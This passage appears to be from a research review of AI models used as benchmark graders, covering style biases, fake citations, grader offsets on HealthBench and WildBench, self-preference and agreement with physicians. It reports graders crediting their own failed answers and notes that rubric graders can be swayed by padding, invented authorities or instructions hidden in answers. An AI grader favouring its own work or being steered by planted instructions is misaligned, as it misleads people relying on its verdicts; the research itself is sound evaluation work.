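A net preference of +83 means, for instance, that the edited version won 90% of the comparisons, lost 7% and tied the rest. The apology did not make the tweets less harmful, so preferring the edited version is a clear error. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant note that models usually apologise when they refuse an unsafe request, and suspect that graders rely on this association.

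The effect was much smaller when the answers came from different models and also differed in other ways. That smaller effect is probably the better guide to how much an edit would affect a benchmark. A gain of 13 percentage points is still far more than chance would produce, since results from GPT-4o and two other graders varied by only 3.1% to 5.7% between identical runs. The 7-point loss from a fake source is closer to that range.

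Graders that agreed with human labels were not always resistant to these edits. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain how a grader could agree with those labels for the wrong reason. If 80% of the safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a grader that only checks for apologies will seem quite accurate.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, had earlier tested GPT-4o for twelve kinds of bias, with a repeat control. To test the effect of emotional tone, they took 500 pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions, one better than the other, and had a model rewrite one answer in each pair to sound emotional. In their example, the model rewrote a simple comparison of two numbers in a regretful tone, writing that the result "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality".

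GPT-4o gave the same verdict in 99.8% of cases when nothing changed, but in only 69.9% after the rewrite. Emotional language generally counted against the answer that contained it. Fearful language had the largest effect and cheerful language the smallest.

This is a large effect on pairs that GPT-4o otherwise judged with almost perfect consistency. Whether it is an error depends on the grader's instructions. A grader that chooses the better answer overall can take melodrama into account, since someone who asks for help with arithmetic may reasonably prefer an answer without it, but a grader that marks a criterion about accuracy should ignore it.

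Ye and colleagues also added fake citations to answers in 150 pairs from human preference data. GPT-4o kept its verdict in 78.7% of cases, compared with 92.5% when the answers were unchanged. Across the graders, invented books and quotations had more effect than invented web addresses. Ye and colleagues describe graders openly favouring answers with citations, whereas the fake source in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's test made GPT-4o's judgement of an answer slightly less favourable. The kind of task and the form of the citation may explain the difference.

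A fake citation changes an answer's content as well as its form, because it falsely claims that a source supports the answer. A careful grader that recognised the fabrication should mark the answer down. Rewarding it is much harder to defend, particularly in medicine, where a reader may trust a dose more because a journal's name appears beside it.

### Grammar, informal language and instructions to ignore style

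A simple way to prevent bias is to tell the grader to ignore style. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) did this in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, with instructions such as "Do NOT penalize for grammar, spelling, punctuation, or writing style". Their graders were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, so the results don't directly apply to GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

The researchers wrote 60 answers in standard academic English, 20 each for mathematics, programming and essay questions. They then made three versions of each, with grammatical errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. One informal solution to an equation ends with "boom x = 4". The graders scored all 240 answers from 1 to 10. On the essays, every edit lowered the average score:

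| Edit to the essays | Points lost, Llama | Points lost, Qwen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, the average effect was only about 0.1 points. The only statistically significant effect there was Qwen's 0.40-point penalty for non-native phrasing in mathematics. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that bias grows as grading becomes more subjective. That is plausible, but both graders gave nearly all the mathematics answers close to full marks, which also left little room for differences.

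The researchers graded each original only once, so they did not measure how much its score varies between runs. This is a smaller problem than usual because they set the temperature at or near zero, and random variation would not lower the average score in all six essay conditions. A more serious problem is that the edits may have changed the content. An equation has the same solution when it is described in slang, but a casual rewrite of an essay can easily make its argument less precise. The researchers wrote the edits themselves and did not report an independent check.

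The experiment also can't show how well the instructions worked, because it didn't test a prompt without them. The graders penalised style despite being told not to, but the instructions may have had no effect or may have prevented a much larger penalty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tried several prompting methods to reduce the bias over hedges and found that some helped, though none solved the problem.

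Paraphrasing changed GPT-4.1's accuracy only slightly in *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), where the model had to find the step at which a multi-step task went wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro reworded the reasoning at that step in 285 records and, as a control, the reasoning at the step before it. GPT-4.1 found the error in 61.1% of the original records, 62.5% of those with the faulty step reworded and 59.3% of the controls.

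Rewording the faulty step is unlikely to have a large effect on accuracy, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.9. This may not hold for rubric grading, because finding an error is a different task from judging whether an answer meets a criterion, and a neutral paraphrase is a milder change than adding slang, hedges or an apology.

### When the content changes but the verdict does not

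A grader can also fail by not reacting to a change that matters. In the test by Bagaria and colleagues described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B gave the expected verdicts on only 37.7% of the pairs of answers, one written to satisfy a HealthBench criterion and the other to violate it.

That figure makes the grader look worse than its individual verdicts do, because a pair counts only if both verdicts are right. A grader that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get both right in 81% of pairs. Across all pairs, this grader gave the intended verdict on about 60% of individual answers, which is still poor because guessing would have been right on 50%. The 219 pairs that received the same verdict twice split almost evenly, with 107 "met" and 112 "not met".

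The answers may have caused some of the failures. Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote them, and the researchers' manual check may have missed some that were not written as intended. HealthBench's negative criteria are a particular problem because some describe dangerous recommendations. To satisfy one of these, Mistral-7B had to make the recommendation, and it may have given safe advice instead. Flawed answers would make Qwen's accuracy look lower than it was, but it is impossible to tell by how much.

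Dev and colleagues ran a similar test with stronger graders. They had a model rewrite responses so that the correct yes-or-no verdict was reversed. On average, the four graders gave the new correct verdict in only 50% of cases on FORTRESS and 63% on HarmBench. On FORTRESS, the graders were less reliable when the meaning changed than when the layout changed.

GPT-4o did much better on records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. It gave the expected verdict on 14 of 16 records edited to break the rubric and on 15 of 16 edited to follow it. People had corrected 14 of the 16 rubric-breaking records by hand. Better edits may partly explain the better result, although the tasks were also different. These results show that GPT-4o can respond to content, at least when the change is real and the rubric is clear.

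### Whether narrow criteria protect against bias

Formatting, tone and wording should affect verdicts on HealthBench's separate criteria less than they affect WildBench's single overall grade. The GPT-4.1 grading prompt that Flathers and colleagues reprint also includes an instruction to decide whether the answer meets the criterion, not whether the answer is good.

Dev and colleagues found that graders were more reliable with yes-or-no verdicts than with essay scores from 1 to 6. Most of this advantage comes from chance, because a random guess is right half the time with two options and one sixth of the time with six. GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts matched the expected result in 70% of cases on FORTRESS and 62% on HarmBench, while its essay scores matched in 48%. After a rough correction for guessing, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its results are 0.40 on FORTRESS, 0.25 on HarmBench and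 0.38 on the essays, so the yes-or-no format no longer has a clear advantage.

The hedging experiment is stronger evidence that asking a narrow question does not stop wording from affecting verdicts. GPT-4o only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference, but an uncertain phrase still changed almost a fifth of its verdicts on GPT-4's correct answers. The effect was smaller in pairwise comparison, although one might expect that format to be more vulnerable.

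A criterion's content may matter more than how narrow it is. Lin removed the criteria and scoring levels from examination rubrics but kept the official answers, and found no measurable change in the grading. With the full rubrics, differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between graders explained only 0.2%. A HealthBench criterion that names a drug and its dose works much like an official answer because it gives the grader a specific fact to look for, which a vague criterion such as "Is overly verbose" does not.

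In his work on law examinations, Nagl concludes that a task-specific rubric improves agreement between model and human graders more than anything else. But he finds that no rubric-based grader is yet robust to manipulation, such as padding, invented legal authorities or instructions hidden in the answer. In one study he reviews, attorneys ranked answers written at three levels of quality, and pairwise comparison reproduced the attorneys' ranking better than rubric scores did.

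Splitting a grade into many criteria doesn't remove a bias that affects them all. If confident wording made GPT-4.1 slightly more likely to mark each factual criterion as met, the small gains would add up. But a researcher can find such a pattern when the criteria are graded separately.

### The missing test on HealthBench and WildBench

A limited search found no study that restyled answers from HealthBench or WildBench and graded both versions with the benchmark's usual grader. The results above show which edits deserve attention, but they can't be used to estimate how many points an edit would add or remove on either benchmark. Most come from pairwise comparisons, safety judgements or short factual answers, and hardly any involve GPT-4.1.

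The missing test would not be difficult to run. A researcher could take 500 HealthBench answers from several models and make three versions of each: one with markdown headings and lists turned into plain paragraphs, one with more cautious wording, and one with a warmer opening. Physicians would confirm that the medical advice had not changed and reject any hedge that altered a clinical claim. GPT-4.1 would then grade the originals twice and each edited version once, with the standard prompt and temperature. The analysis should separate criteria about communication, where a different verdict may be deserved, from those about accuracy and completeness.

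Five hundred answers with about ten criteria each give 5,000 verdicts per round. If 8% of them, or 400, changed between two rounds, chance would typically produce a net change of about 20 verdicts, or 0.4%. Verdicts on the same answer tend to change together, so the uncertainty would be larger, but the test should still detect a shift of 1 or 2 percentage points. A shift of that size is roughly the gap between the first and fifth models in Flathers and colleagues' mental-health ranking.

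Grammar and informal language are less of a concern when comparing models, which rarely make grammatical mistakes or write informally. They could affect the scores of the physicians' own answers on HealthBench. Rewriting those answers in a chatbot's style, with the same advice, and grading them again would show how much of their low score was due to presentation.

On WildBench, the researcher would compare average grades instead of counting verdicts, and would need to leave out tasks where the user asked for a particular style or format. Small effects would matter there, because an edit that raised the average grade by only 0.1 would add 2 points on the leaderboard.

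## How much the choice of grader changes the score

The grader offset is the difference in score when two graders mark the same answers. On HealthBench it can exceed ten points out of 100, more than the 8.6 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of the six OpenAI models compared earlier.

### Offsets on HealthBench

The clearest case comes from *MeditronFO*. OpenAI had published HealthBench scores for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The study ran the same model at the same low reasoning effort and had two other open-weight models grade the answers:

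| Grader | Full set | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's figures) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma and Qwen graded the same answers, while GPT-4.1 graded different answers from the same model. That difference could explain part of the gap to GPT-4.1's scores, but probably not much of it. The scores Gemma gave on the full set and Hard are higher even than the 57.6 and 30.0 that OpenAI reported at high reasoning effort.

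The gap between two graders' scores can vary across subsets of a benchmark, so no single constant converts one grader's scores into the other's. Gemma's scores were 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1's on the full set, 11.6 higher on Hard and 6.4 lower on Consensus. According to *MeditronFO*, Gemma is more lenient on criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations and stricter on the 34 general criteria that make up Consensus.

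On the full set and Hard, the offsets are roughly proportional to the points GPT-4.1 withheld. It withheld 47.0 points on the full set and 77.2 on Hard. Gemma awarded about 15% of those points in both cases, and Qwen about 35%. A lenient grader helps weak models most because they fail more criteria, which gives it more chances to be lenient. If those percentages held for other models, two models with scores of 30 and 50 under GPT-4.1 would get 40.5 and 57.5 from Gemma and 54.5 and 67.5 from Qwen. The gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 17 under Gemma and 13 under Qwen. However, one model is weak evidence for this pattern, and the pattern does not hold on Consensus.

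### Conclusions that depend on the grader

Offsets between graders distort a comparison most when the systems were scored by different graders. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) tested a medical system that the company TietAI built from Google's Gemini models. On HealthBench Professional, its final version scored 0.627 under GPT-5.4, the benchmark's standard grader, and 0.659 under Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians has a published score of 0.590 under GPT-5.4. TietAI's system leads by 3.7 points when GPT-5.4 grades both systems, but by 6.9 points if its Gemini score is used instead. An earlier version scored 0.578 under GPT-5.4, about a point behind OpenAI's system, but its score of 0.674 under Gemini would have put it 8.4 points ahead.

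The difference between the two graders' scores ranged from 3 to nearly 10 points across versions of this system. The last revision cut the average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. The GPT-5.4 score rose by about 1 point, while the Gemini score fell by about 2. (A footnote in the paper reports the Gemini change as a rise, but the version table and the headline result both show a fall.) Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The scores may also have moved in opposite directions because of the benchmark's length adjustment, which adds 4.7 points for a cut of that size. If only the GPT-5.4 scores include that adjustment, both graders gave the shorter answers less credit for their content.

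Changing the grader can also reverse a result even when the answers and the comparison stay the same. *MeditronFO* asked three models to choose between answers from EuroLLM-9B and its medically trained version. The trained version won 34% of the comparisons under Qwen3.8-27B, 51% under Gemma-4-31B and 71% under Muse-Glimmer-30B, with ties counted as half a win. Muse-Glimmer uses the same chat format as gpt-oss-120b, which wrote the training answers, so this similarity may have influenced its verdicts.

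Sometimes a single criterion causes most of the difference between two graders' scores. Gumus had two graders mark four AI agents' answers to questions about clinical evidence. On questions where the agents could find the relevant review, the graders agreed on 94% of 8,047 verdicts. But the second grader's average scores were 4 to 10 points lower, and it separated three pairs of agents that the first did not. Most of the disagreement concerned a 4-point penalty for citing an irrelevant source, in a rubric that offers only 10 to 12 points in total. In a subset of 169 answers, the first grader applied this penalty to 1% and the second to 43%. When Gumus left that criterion out, neither grader separated any pair.

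Gumus also cites WellnessBench, a benchmark of health conversations with adolescents, where switching to a new grader changed the pass rates of three of the four models by 9 to 22 percentage points. Pass rates can exaggerate a difference between graders, because one changed verdict may turn a pass into a fail.

### When graders agree

These results seem at first to conflict with Lin's finding that the grader's identity explained only 0.2% of the variation in examination marks. Another 4.3% came from graders differing in how they marked particular answers. Each grader's average mark was within 1.2 points of the mean for the panel of six. Replacing the two most expensive graders with the two cheapest changed an answer's mark by an average of 1.9 points.

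Part of the explanation is that the answers in Lin's experiment earned about 87% of the marks, so a grader that gave back 15% of the missing marks, as Gemma did on HealthBench, would have raised the average by only 2 points. A grader's offset can also matter even when graders account for little of the variation in scores. Suppose that answers have a standard deviation of 30 points and graders' offsets have one of 5. The graders then account for 25 / (900 + 25), or less than 3%, of the variance. But two equally good models could easily end up 5 points apart if different graders marked them, however many answers the benchmark contained.

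The official answers probably explain much of the rest. Lin had the six graders mark the answers to twelve questions three times, with less guidance each time:

| What the grader received | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---:|
| Criteria, scoring levels and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Without the official answers, the graders gave marks 7.4 points higher and became much worse at telling answers apart. They could still do this on one mathematics question and one civics question, where they could work out the answer themselves. On questions where they needed the official answer, the spread between the six writers' marks shrank to about a third. Reasoning effort also began to affect the marks. Those from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna differed from the earlier consensus by 14.3 points at low effort and 11.4 points at high effort.

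HealthBench has criteria but no official answers, and Lin did not test that combination separately. However, three of the twelve questions were essay questions that had criteria but no official answer. The graders scored all six writers' essays within 4 points of one another, whatever guidance the graders received. The essays may have been equally good, so this result doesn't show whether criteria alone are enough.

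Many HealthBench criteria contain the answer, such as those that name a drug and its dose. But a grader needs medical knowledge to decide whether a reply fabricates clinical information, and some graders have more of it than others. Gemma and Qwen gave the same answers to the full set scores that were 9.4 points apart, which should not have happened if most criteria contained the answer. Graders therefore seem to have more discretion on HealthBench than they had on Lin's examinations.

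In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) varied the rubric and the grader while keeping the answers fixed. The answers were reports on security flaws in simulated cloud systems, and a report had to satisfy every check to pass. With human-written checks, three Claude models passed between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports. With model-written checks, they passed at most 4.2%, mainly because those checks required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing the flaws. Changing the rubric moved the pass rate by more than 90 percentage points, compared with about 4 for changing the grader.

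The same three graders disagreed when the rubric let them set their own standard. Asgari and colleagues asked them for a general grade from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a pass. Claude Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. WildBench's grade from 1 to 10 leaves similar room for a grader's own standard, which is a reason to expect either GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o to score consistently higher than the other. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus all came from one company, so models from different families might have agreed less, even on the checklists.

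### Self-preference

An offset that is the same for every model changes the scores but leaves the ranking alone. Self-preference can change the ranking, because it raises the scores of the grader's own answers or those of its relatives. Pombal and colleagues measured it on HealthBench by having twelve models answer the questions and grade one another's answers as well as their own. They calculated this ratio:

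self-preference ratio = (share of its own failed criteria that a grader wrongly credits) / (average share for unrelated models)

GPT-5's own answers failed 12,054 criteria, and GPT-5 as grader wrongly credited 998 of them, or 8.3%. The average was 5.4% for answers from unrelated models, meaning those outside the grader's family, which gives a ratio of 1.54. A grader that was equally lenient with all models would have a ratio of 1.

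| Grader | Wrong credit, own answers | Wrong credit, unrelated models | Ratio | Shift in own score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 10.2% | 9.1% | 1.12 | +0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1.00 | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 | −0.2 |

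The last column shows how many points a grader added to its own HealthBench score, after allowing for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B has a modest ratio but the largest shift, 10.9 points, because it makes so many errors. Several other small graders also overrated its answers, by 3 to 5 points, so self-preference explains only part of that shift. Claude Sonnet can have a ratio below 1 and a positive shift because the ratio does not count points that a grader wrongly withholds.

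A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the majority vote of five models. These were the last five in the table, with Gemma 3 27B in place of the 4B version. No physician checked these votes. GPT-5 wrote the highest-scoring answers in the study, and it may sometimes have been right to credit them when the majority did not. Comparing GPT-5 only with other strong models lowered its ratio to 1.38. Removing the related model gpt-oss-120b from the vote raised the ratio to 1.67.

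Evidence from programming supports the idea that GPT-5 grades its own work too generously. On LiveCodeBench, the graders predicted whether a program would pass each test, and running the program showed whether they were right. GPT-5 wrongly predicted a pass on 38% of the tests that its own programs failed, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models. It may have misread a problem in the same way when writing and when grading, which would not be favouritism in the ordinary sense but would distort a leaderboard just as much.

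Pombal and colleagues also estimated which HealthBench criteria strengthen self-preference. They report odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. The ratio was slightly raised for negative criteria, at 1.08. It was about 2.1 for conversations on emergency referrals and global health and 6.5 for those on expertise-tailored communication, but the last estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 1.1 to 38. Criteria that test communication quality showed no effect, at 0.97. Self-preference may therefore be stronger in conversations where the answer has to suit its reader, but there is no sign that it is stronger for criteria about style.

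Answer length may play a part too. Across all twelve graders, the ratio rose from 0.96 for the shortest quarter of their own answers to 1.10 for the longest. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer answers are harder to evaluate.

Lin found no self-preference among the examination graders. Graders from both model families scored Claude Sonnet 5's answers slightly above GPT-5.6 Luna's, by 1.2 points for the Luna graders and 0.3 for the Claude graders. Marks were high and the graders had official answers to check against, which left little room for favouritism.

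Pombal and colleagues did not test GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, and the ratios for two other OpenAI models, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, differed too much to predict whether either grader favours OpenAI's models. Any such bias would matter for HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 often grades OpenAI's newer models alongside their competitors. It could matter even more for WB-Reward, where GPT-4o compares answers in pairs. When the researchers tested several formats on IFEval, a benchmark of simple instructions that a program can check, self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison. One of WB-Reward's three baselines is GPT-4 Turbo, so if GPT-4o favoured answers from OpenAI models, it would lower other companies' scores against that baseline.

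### Panels of graders

A panel that takes the majority verdict should dilute any one member's self-preference. Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five models, one from each family. On LiveCodeBench, the panel cut the ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20.2 to 4.2 and significantly reduced the ratios of three other members. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but there were so few errors that this could be chance. They did not measure the effect of a panel on HealthBench, where they used a panel as the reference.

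Voting doesn't help when the graders make the same mistakes. In 60 IFEval cases, every model had failed the same instruction, so the right verdict was always "not met". The five graders' verdicts still agreed more than expected by chance, which means they tended to mark the same failures as "met".

Pombal and colleagues attribute a panel's effectiveness to the accuracy of its members, but their regression doesn't support this. It relates the members' accuracy to the average of their individual ratios, not to the panel's ratio. The relationship is also positive, meaning that more accurate graders tended to show more self-preference.

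Lin's panels improved reliability very little. The average intraclass correlation was 0.923 for panels of two and 0.922 for the full panel of six. But the worst pair reached only 0.869, and the worst of the larger panels did better. Adding a second grader is therefore a cheap way to guard against an unlucky choice.

A panel's scores have their own offset. The three graders' average score for gpt-oss-120b on the full HealthBench set is 60.7, which is not comparable with GPT-4.1's 53.0. Researchers who switch from one grader to a panel still have to regrade the older models.

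### Rewording, reordering and splitting the rubric

Rewording or reordering a rubric can also change a grader's verdicts, even if the meaning stays the same. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) reversed the order of the criteria in some rubrics and paraphrased others, then measured how well GPT-4o-mini's scores matched human ones. Agreement tended to shift more with methods that relied directly on the original rubric text. It shifted less when the rubric was short and simple. Their own method, which fixes a detailed checklist in advance and adjusts the scores to match human marks, was steadier. They did not repeat this test with GPT-4o.

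When GPT-4o scored the same texts using four existing methods, its weighted kappa with human marks ranged from 0.39 to 0.49 on student essays and from 0.09 to 0.34 on summaries. The grading method can therefore affect agreement a great deal even when the model stays the same, so a paper that names only the model gives an incomplete description of its grading.

Asgari and colleagues cite work by Ding and others in which small edits to a rubric shifted a grader's preferences by up to 27.9%, although the edits kept the criteria intact and passed the usual checks. In their own experiments, Asgari and colleagues found that the rubric's layout usually made little difference. The one large exception was on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that people had checked against source documents. There, a grader passed 41% of the faithful answers when the rubric was a ten-item checklist and 75% when the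 same ten items formed a single paragraph.

The rule for combining the verdicts probably explains this. On the checklist, a single "no" failed an answer, while a grader that read the items as a paragraph could overlook a borderline fault. A checker that wrongly fails 5% of good answers on each of ten independent items will reject about 40% of them overall. HealthBench adds up points instead, so a wrong verdict affects only the points for that criterion.

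Sunkavalli found that marking essays one criterion at a time reduces the halo effect, but it may not reduce self-preference. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues saw slightly more self-preference when a grader received one criterion at a time than when it received them all together. They suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a grader to explain away a failure. The difference was small, and they left GPT-5 and the Claude models out of the comparison to save money, so the result is a weak argument against HealthBench's practice of grading each criterion separately.

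### Grading the same answer again

Variation between a grader's repeated marks adds little error to a benchmark's average compared with these offsets. In Lin's experiment, 73% of repeated marks were identical, and a grader's marks for the same answer had a standard deviation of 5 points. Averaging reduces this to about 1 point over 24 questions and less than 0.1 over 5,000 answers. More reasoning effort made the graders more consistent. For example, Luna's standard deviation fell from 8.0 points at low effort to 3.8 at high.

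Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model choose the most likely next word each time, but it doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. A server usually processes many requests together, and the mix of requests can slightly change the rounding in its calculations. If "met" and "not met" are almost equally likely, this small difference can change the verdict. *MeditronFO* attributes small differences between its runs to this batching.

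Comparable figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 on HealthBench or WildBench are hard to find. A researcher can produce them cheaply by having each model grade a few hundred answers twice, which would show how far to trust a single answer's score.

### Model versions and retirement

OpenAI has released several versions of GPT-4o, and a request that gives only the general name goes to whichever version OpenAI has assigned to that name. A dated name, like the one Flathers and colleagues used for GPT-4.1, avoids this ambiguity by specifying the version. Gumus treats each version of a grader as a different marker and records the model, its settings, and the prompt and rubric versions with every score.

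Researchers have more control over open-weight graders because they can keep a copy of the model, but the software that runs it can still change. Between two of Gumus's experiments, an update to that software changed a default sampling setting for the tested agents. The same could happen to a grader if researchers don't specify every setting themselves.

OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT, but developers may lose access to them on a different date. Anyone planning a long series of comparisons should check OpenAI's current retirement dates.

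Once a grader is no longer available, nobody can score a new model on the same scale as the grader's published results. Suppose a new model scores 58 on the full HealthBench set with Gemma as the grader. That is about 2 points behind gpt-oss-120b, which scored 59.9 with Gemma. Comparing the 58 with gpt-oss-120b's published score of 53.0, which came from GPT-4.1, would wrongly put the new model 5 points ahead.

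Researchers can avoid this error by having the replacement grade both the old and new answers, if someone saved the old ones. Otherwise they have to regenerate the old answers, which is impossible if the model that wrote them has also been retired. Regrading may also change how much progress the field seems to have made. If the replacement is more lenient, especially toward weak models, as Gemma and Qwen may be, the older models will gain more points than the newer ones, and the improvement between them will look smaller.

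## How well graders agree with physicians and other people

When two graders' scores for the same answers differ by ten points, comparing the scores can't show which grader is more accurate. Comparing each grader with human labels can help, and much of the best evidence of this kind comes from medicine. But physicians often disagree about the same answer, so a grader's agreement with physicians means little unless we also know how well physicians agree with one another.

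### The HealthBench meta-evaluation

OpenAI tested its HealthBench grader against physicians who had marked the same answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data, in which 186 physicians gave 60,896 labels to 29,511 cases from 3,671 conversations. Each case combines a conversation, one model's answer and one criterion, and each label records whether a physician decided that the answer met the criterion. Cases have two to five labels each, and 94.1% have exactly two.

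GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 on these labels. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would have scored about 0.44.

Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a random sample of 3,000 labelled examples before using GPT-4.1 to grade Google's AI summaries. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707, and physicians compared with one another scored 0.681. Hisada and colleagues ran a smaller check with other graders, on 852 of the physicians' labels. Their graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674, below the physicians' 0.728.

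The main limit of this evidence is that the labels cover only the 34 consensus criteria. They don't cover the thousands written for single conversations, which largely determine the score on the full set. Agnoli and colleagues used their result to justify grading Google's summaries, mostly against criteria of this second, untested kind.

Borgohain and Mariathas had three models classify the statements in the consensus criteria, and 70% called for a value judgement, such as whether advice was appropriate. GPT-4.1 may well do better on criteria that name specifics, such as a drug and its dose, because these should be easier to mark. But graders can treat the two kinds differently, as Gemma did in the earlier comparison with GPT-4.1, so a good result on one kind doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

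The answers also date from no later than the benchmark's release in May 2025, and newer models may make mistakes that are harder for both physicians and graders to catch.

### How high agreement could go

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's score reflects disagreement among physicians more than a weakness of the model. In 22.5% of cases, two physicians gave opposite labels, so no verdict could match both.

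Disagreement between physicians limits a grader's score, but a rough calculation puts the limit well above 0.709. If every case has two labels, 77% of labels are "met" and physicians disagree in 22% of cases, then both physicians chose "met" in 66% of cases and "not met" in 12%. A grader that got all of those cases right would have a macro F1 between 0.81 and 0.87, depending on how it graded the split cases. To score 0.709, it would have to be wrong in about a tenth of the cases on which the physicians agreed.

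The same figures give a macro F1 of about 0.69 and a kappa of only 0.38 between two physicians. The macro F1 is close to the 0.681 that Agnoli and colleagues measured. A grader that matches this level of agreement meets a low standard.

A grader that makes fewer careless mistakes than physicians can also agree with a physician more often than a second physician does. Suppose each physician mislabels 10% of clear-cut cases at random. Two physicians will then agree on 82% of them, while a grader that made no mistakes would agree with each physician on 90%. A grader that agreed with each physician on 85% would exceed the physicians' 82% but still make some mistakes, and those could all favour the same kind of answer.

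### Where physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas also estimated how much of the variation in the physicians' labels came from different sources:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---:|
| Which physician gave the label | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it concerned | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The first figure measures whether some physicians are generally more lenient than others. It is small, so few seem to be. Seven physicians had unusual marking patterns, but removing their labels lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

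The last figure includes both unexplained disagreement and real differences between answers, since an answer that meets a criterion should get a different label from one that doesn't. Based on the disagreement rate, disagreement about the same case accounts for about 61% of all the variation, including the 2.4% from leniency. Subtracting leniency leaves roughly 59 of the 81.8 points as unexplained disagreement. The other 23 reflect differences between answers that physicians agreed on.

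The researchers looked for features that would predict disagreement and mostly failed to find any. Which criterion the physicians were marking explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of it. None of the 300 pairs of medical specialties differed significantly, and neither did longer answers cause significantly more disagreement than shorter ones. (This doesn't rule out a shared preference for long answers, which would not make physicians disagree.)

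Missing information had the clearest effect. Physicians had sorted some of the conversations by whether the user left out something important or the medical question itself was uncertain:

| Type of conversation | Disagreement rate |
|---|---:|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Genuine medical uncertainty had almost no effect on disagreement among physicians, perhaps because they can agree that a good answer should admit it. When the user has left out information, physicians have to decide whether the answer should have asked for it, and they may imagine different patients. Even so, the distinction between medical uncertainty and missing information explains only about 3% of the disagreement.

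A physician may also mark the same case differently a second time. No physician marked a case twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement would disappear if each physician's label were an average of several attempts.

### Later tests against physicians

Three newer medical benchmarks have tested graders on criteria written for individual cases, which HealthBench's labels leave out. The first two report macro F1:

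| Benchmark | Criteria marked | Between physicians | Graders |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| ClinConsensus | 82,500 | 0.772 | GPT-5.1: 0.759; trained Qwen3-8B: 0.826 |
| JHealthBench-L | 997 | 0.756 | nine configurations: 0.795 to 0.851 |

The scores in different rows aren't comparable because the first benchmark compares graders with two separate groups of physicians, while the second compares them with labels that physicians settled on after discussing their disagreements.

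Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, wrote 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. To test their graders, they had two groups of physicians mark the same eleven models' answers to 250 cases. The first group had 90 physicians, mostly residents, and the second had 45, mostly more senior. GPT-5.1's macro F1 was 0.779 against the first group and 0.738 against the second. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, did slightly better without special training, at 0.782 and 0.771. Training it on physicians' labels raised these figures to 0.844 and 0.808.

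GPT-5.1's main problem was that it graded too strictly, marking 36.9% of criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups. The researchers still chose it as their main grader, partly because it had not been trained on their physicians' labels. The choice of grader affects scores more than rankings, since GPT-5.1 and the trained grader agreed on four of the top five models.

The trained grader's advantage may not carry over to new questions. The researchers tested it on answers from eleven models that were absent from its training data, but those answers appear to concern the same 250 cases it was trained on. It could therefore have learned how often physicians mark each criterion as met. That would help it predict their verdicts, much as the classifier described earlier predicted a grader's HealthBench verdicts from the criteria alone.

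Hisada and colleagues tested nine grader configurations before scoring models on their Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. Two physicians marked one answer to each of 77 conversations, and a group that included physicians resolved their disagreements. Every configuration gave lower scores than the agreed labels did. Four of the nine show the pattern:

| Grader | Macro F1 | Average bias in points | Average error on one conversation |
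|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 | −4.6 | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −8.7 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 0.847 | −13.0 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | −21.9 | 26.1 |

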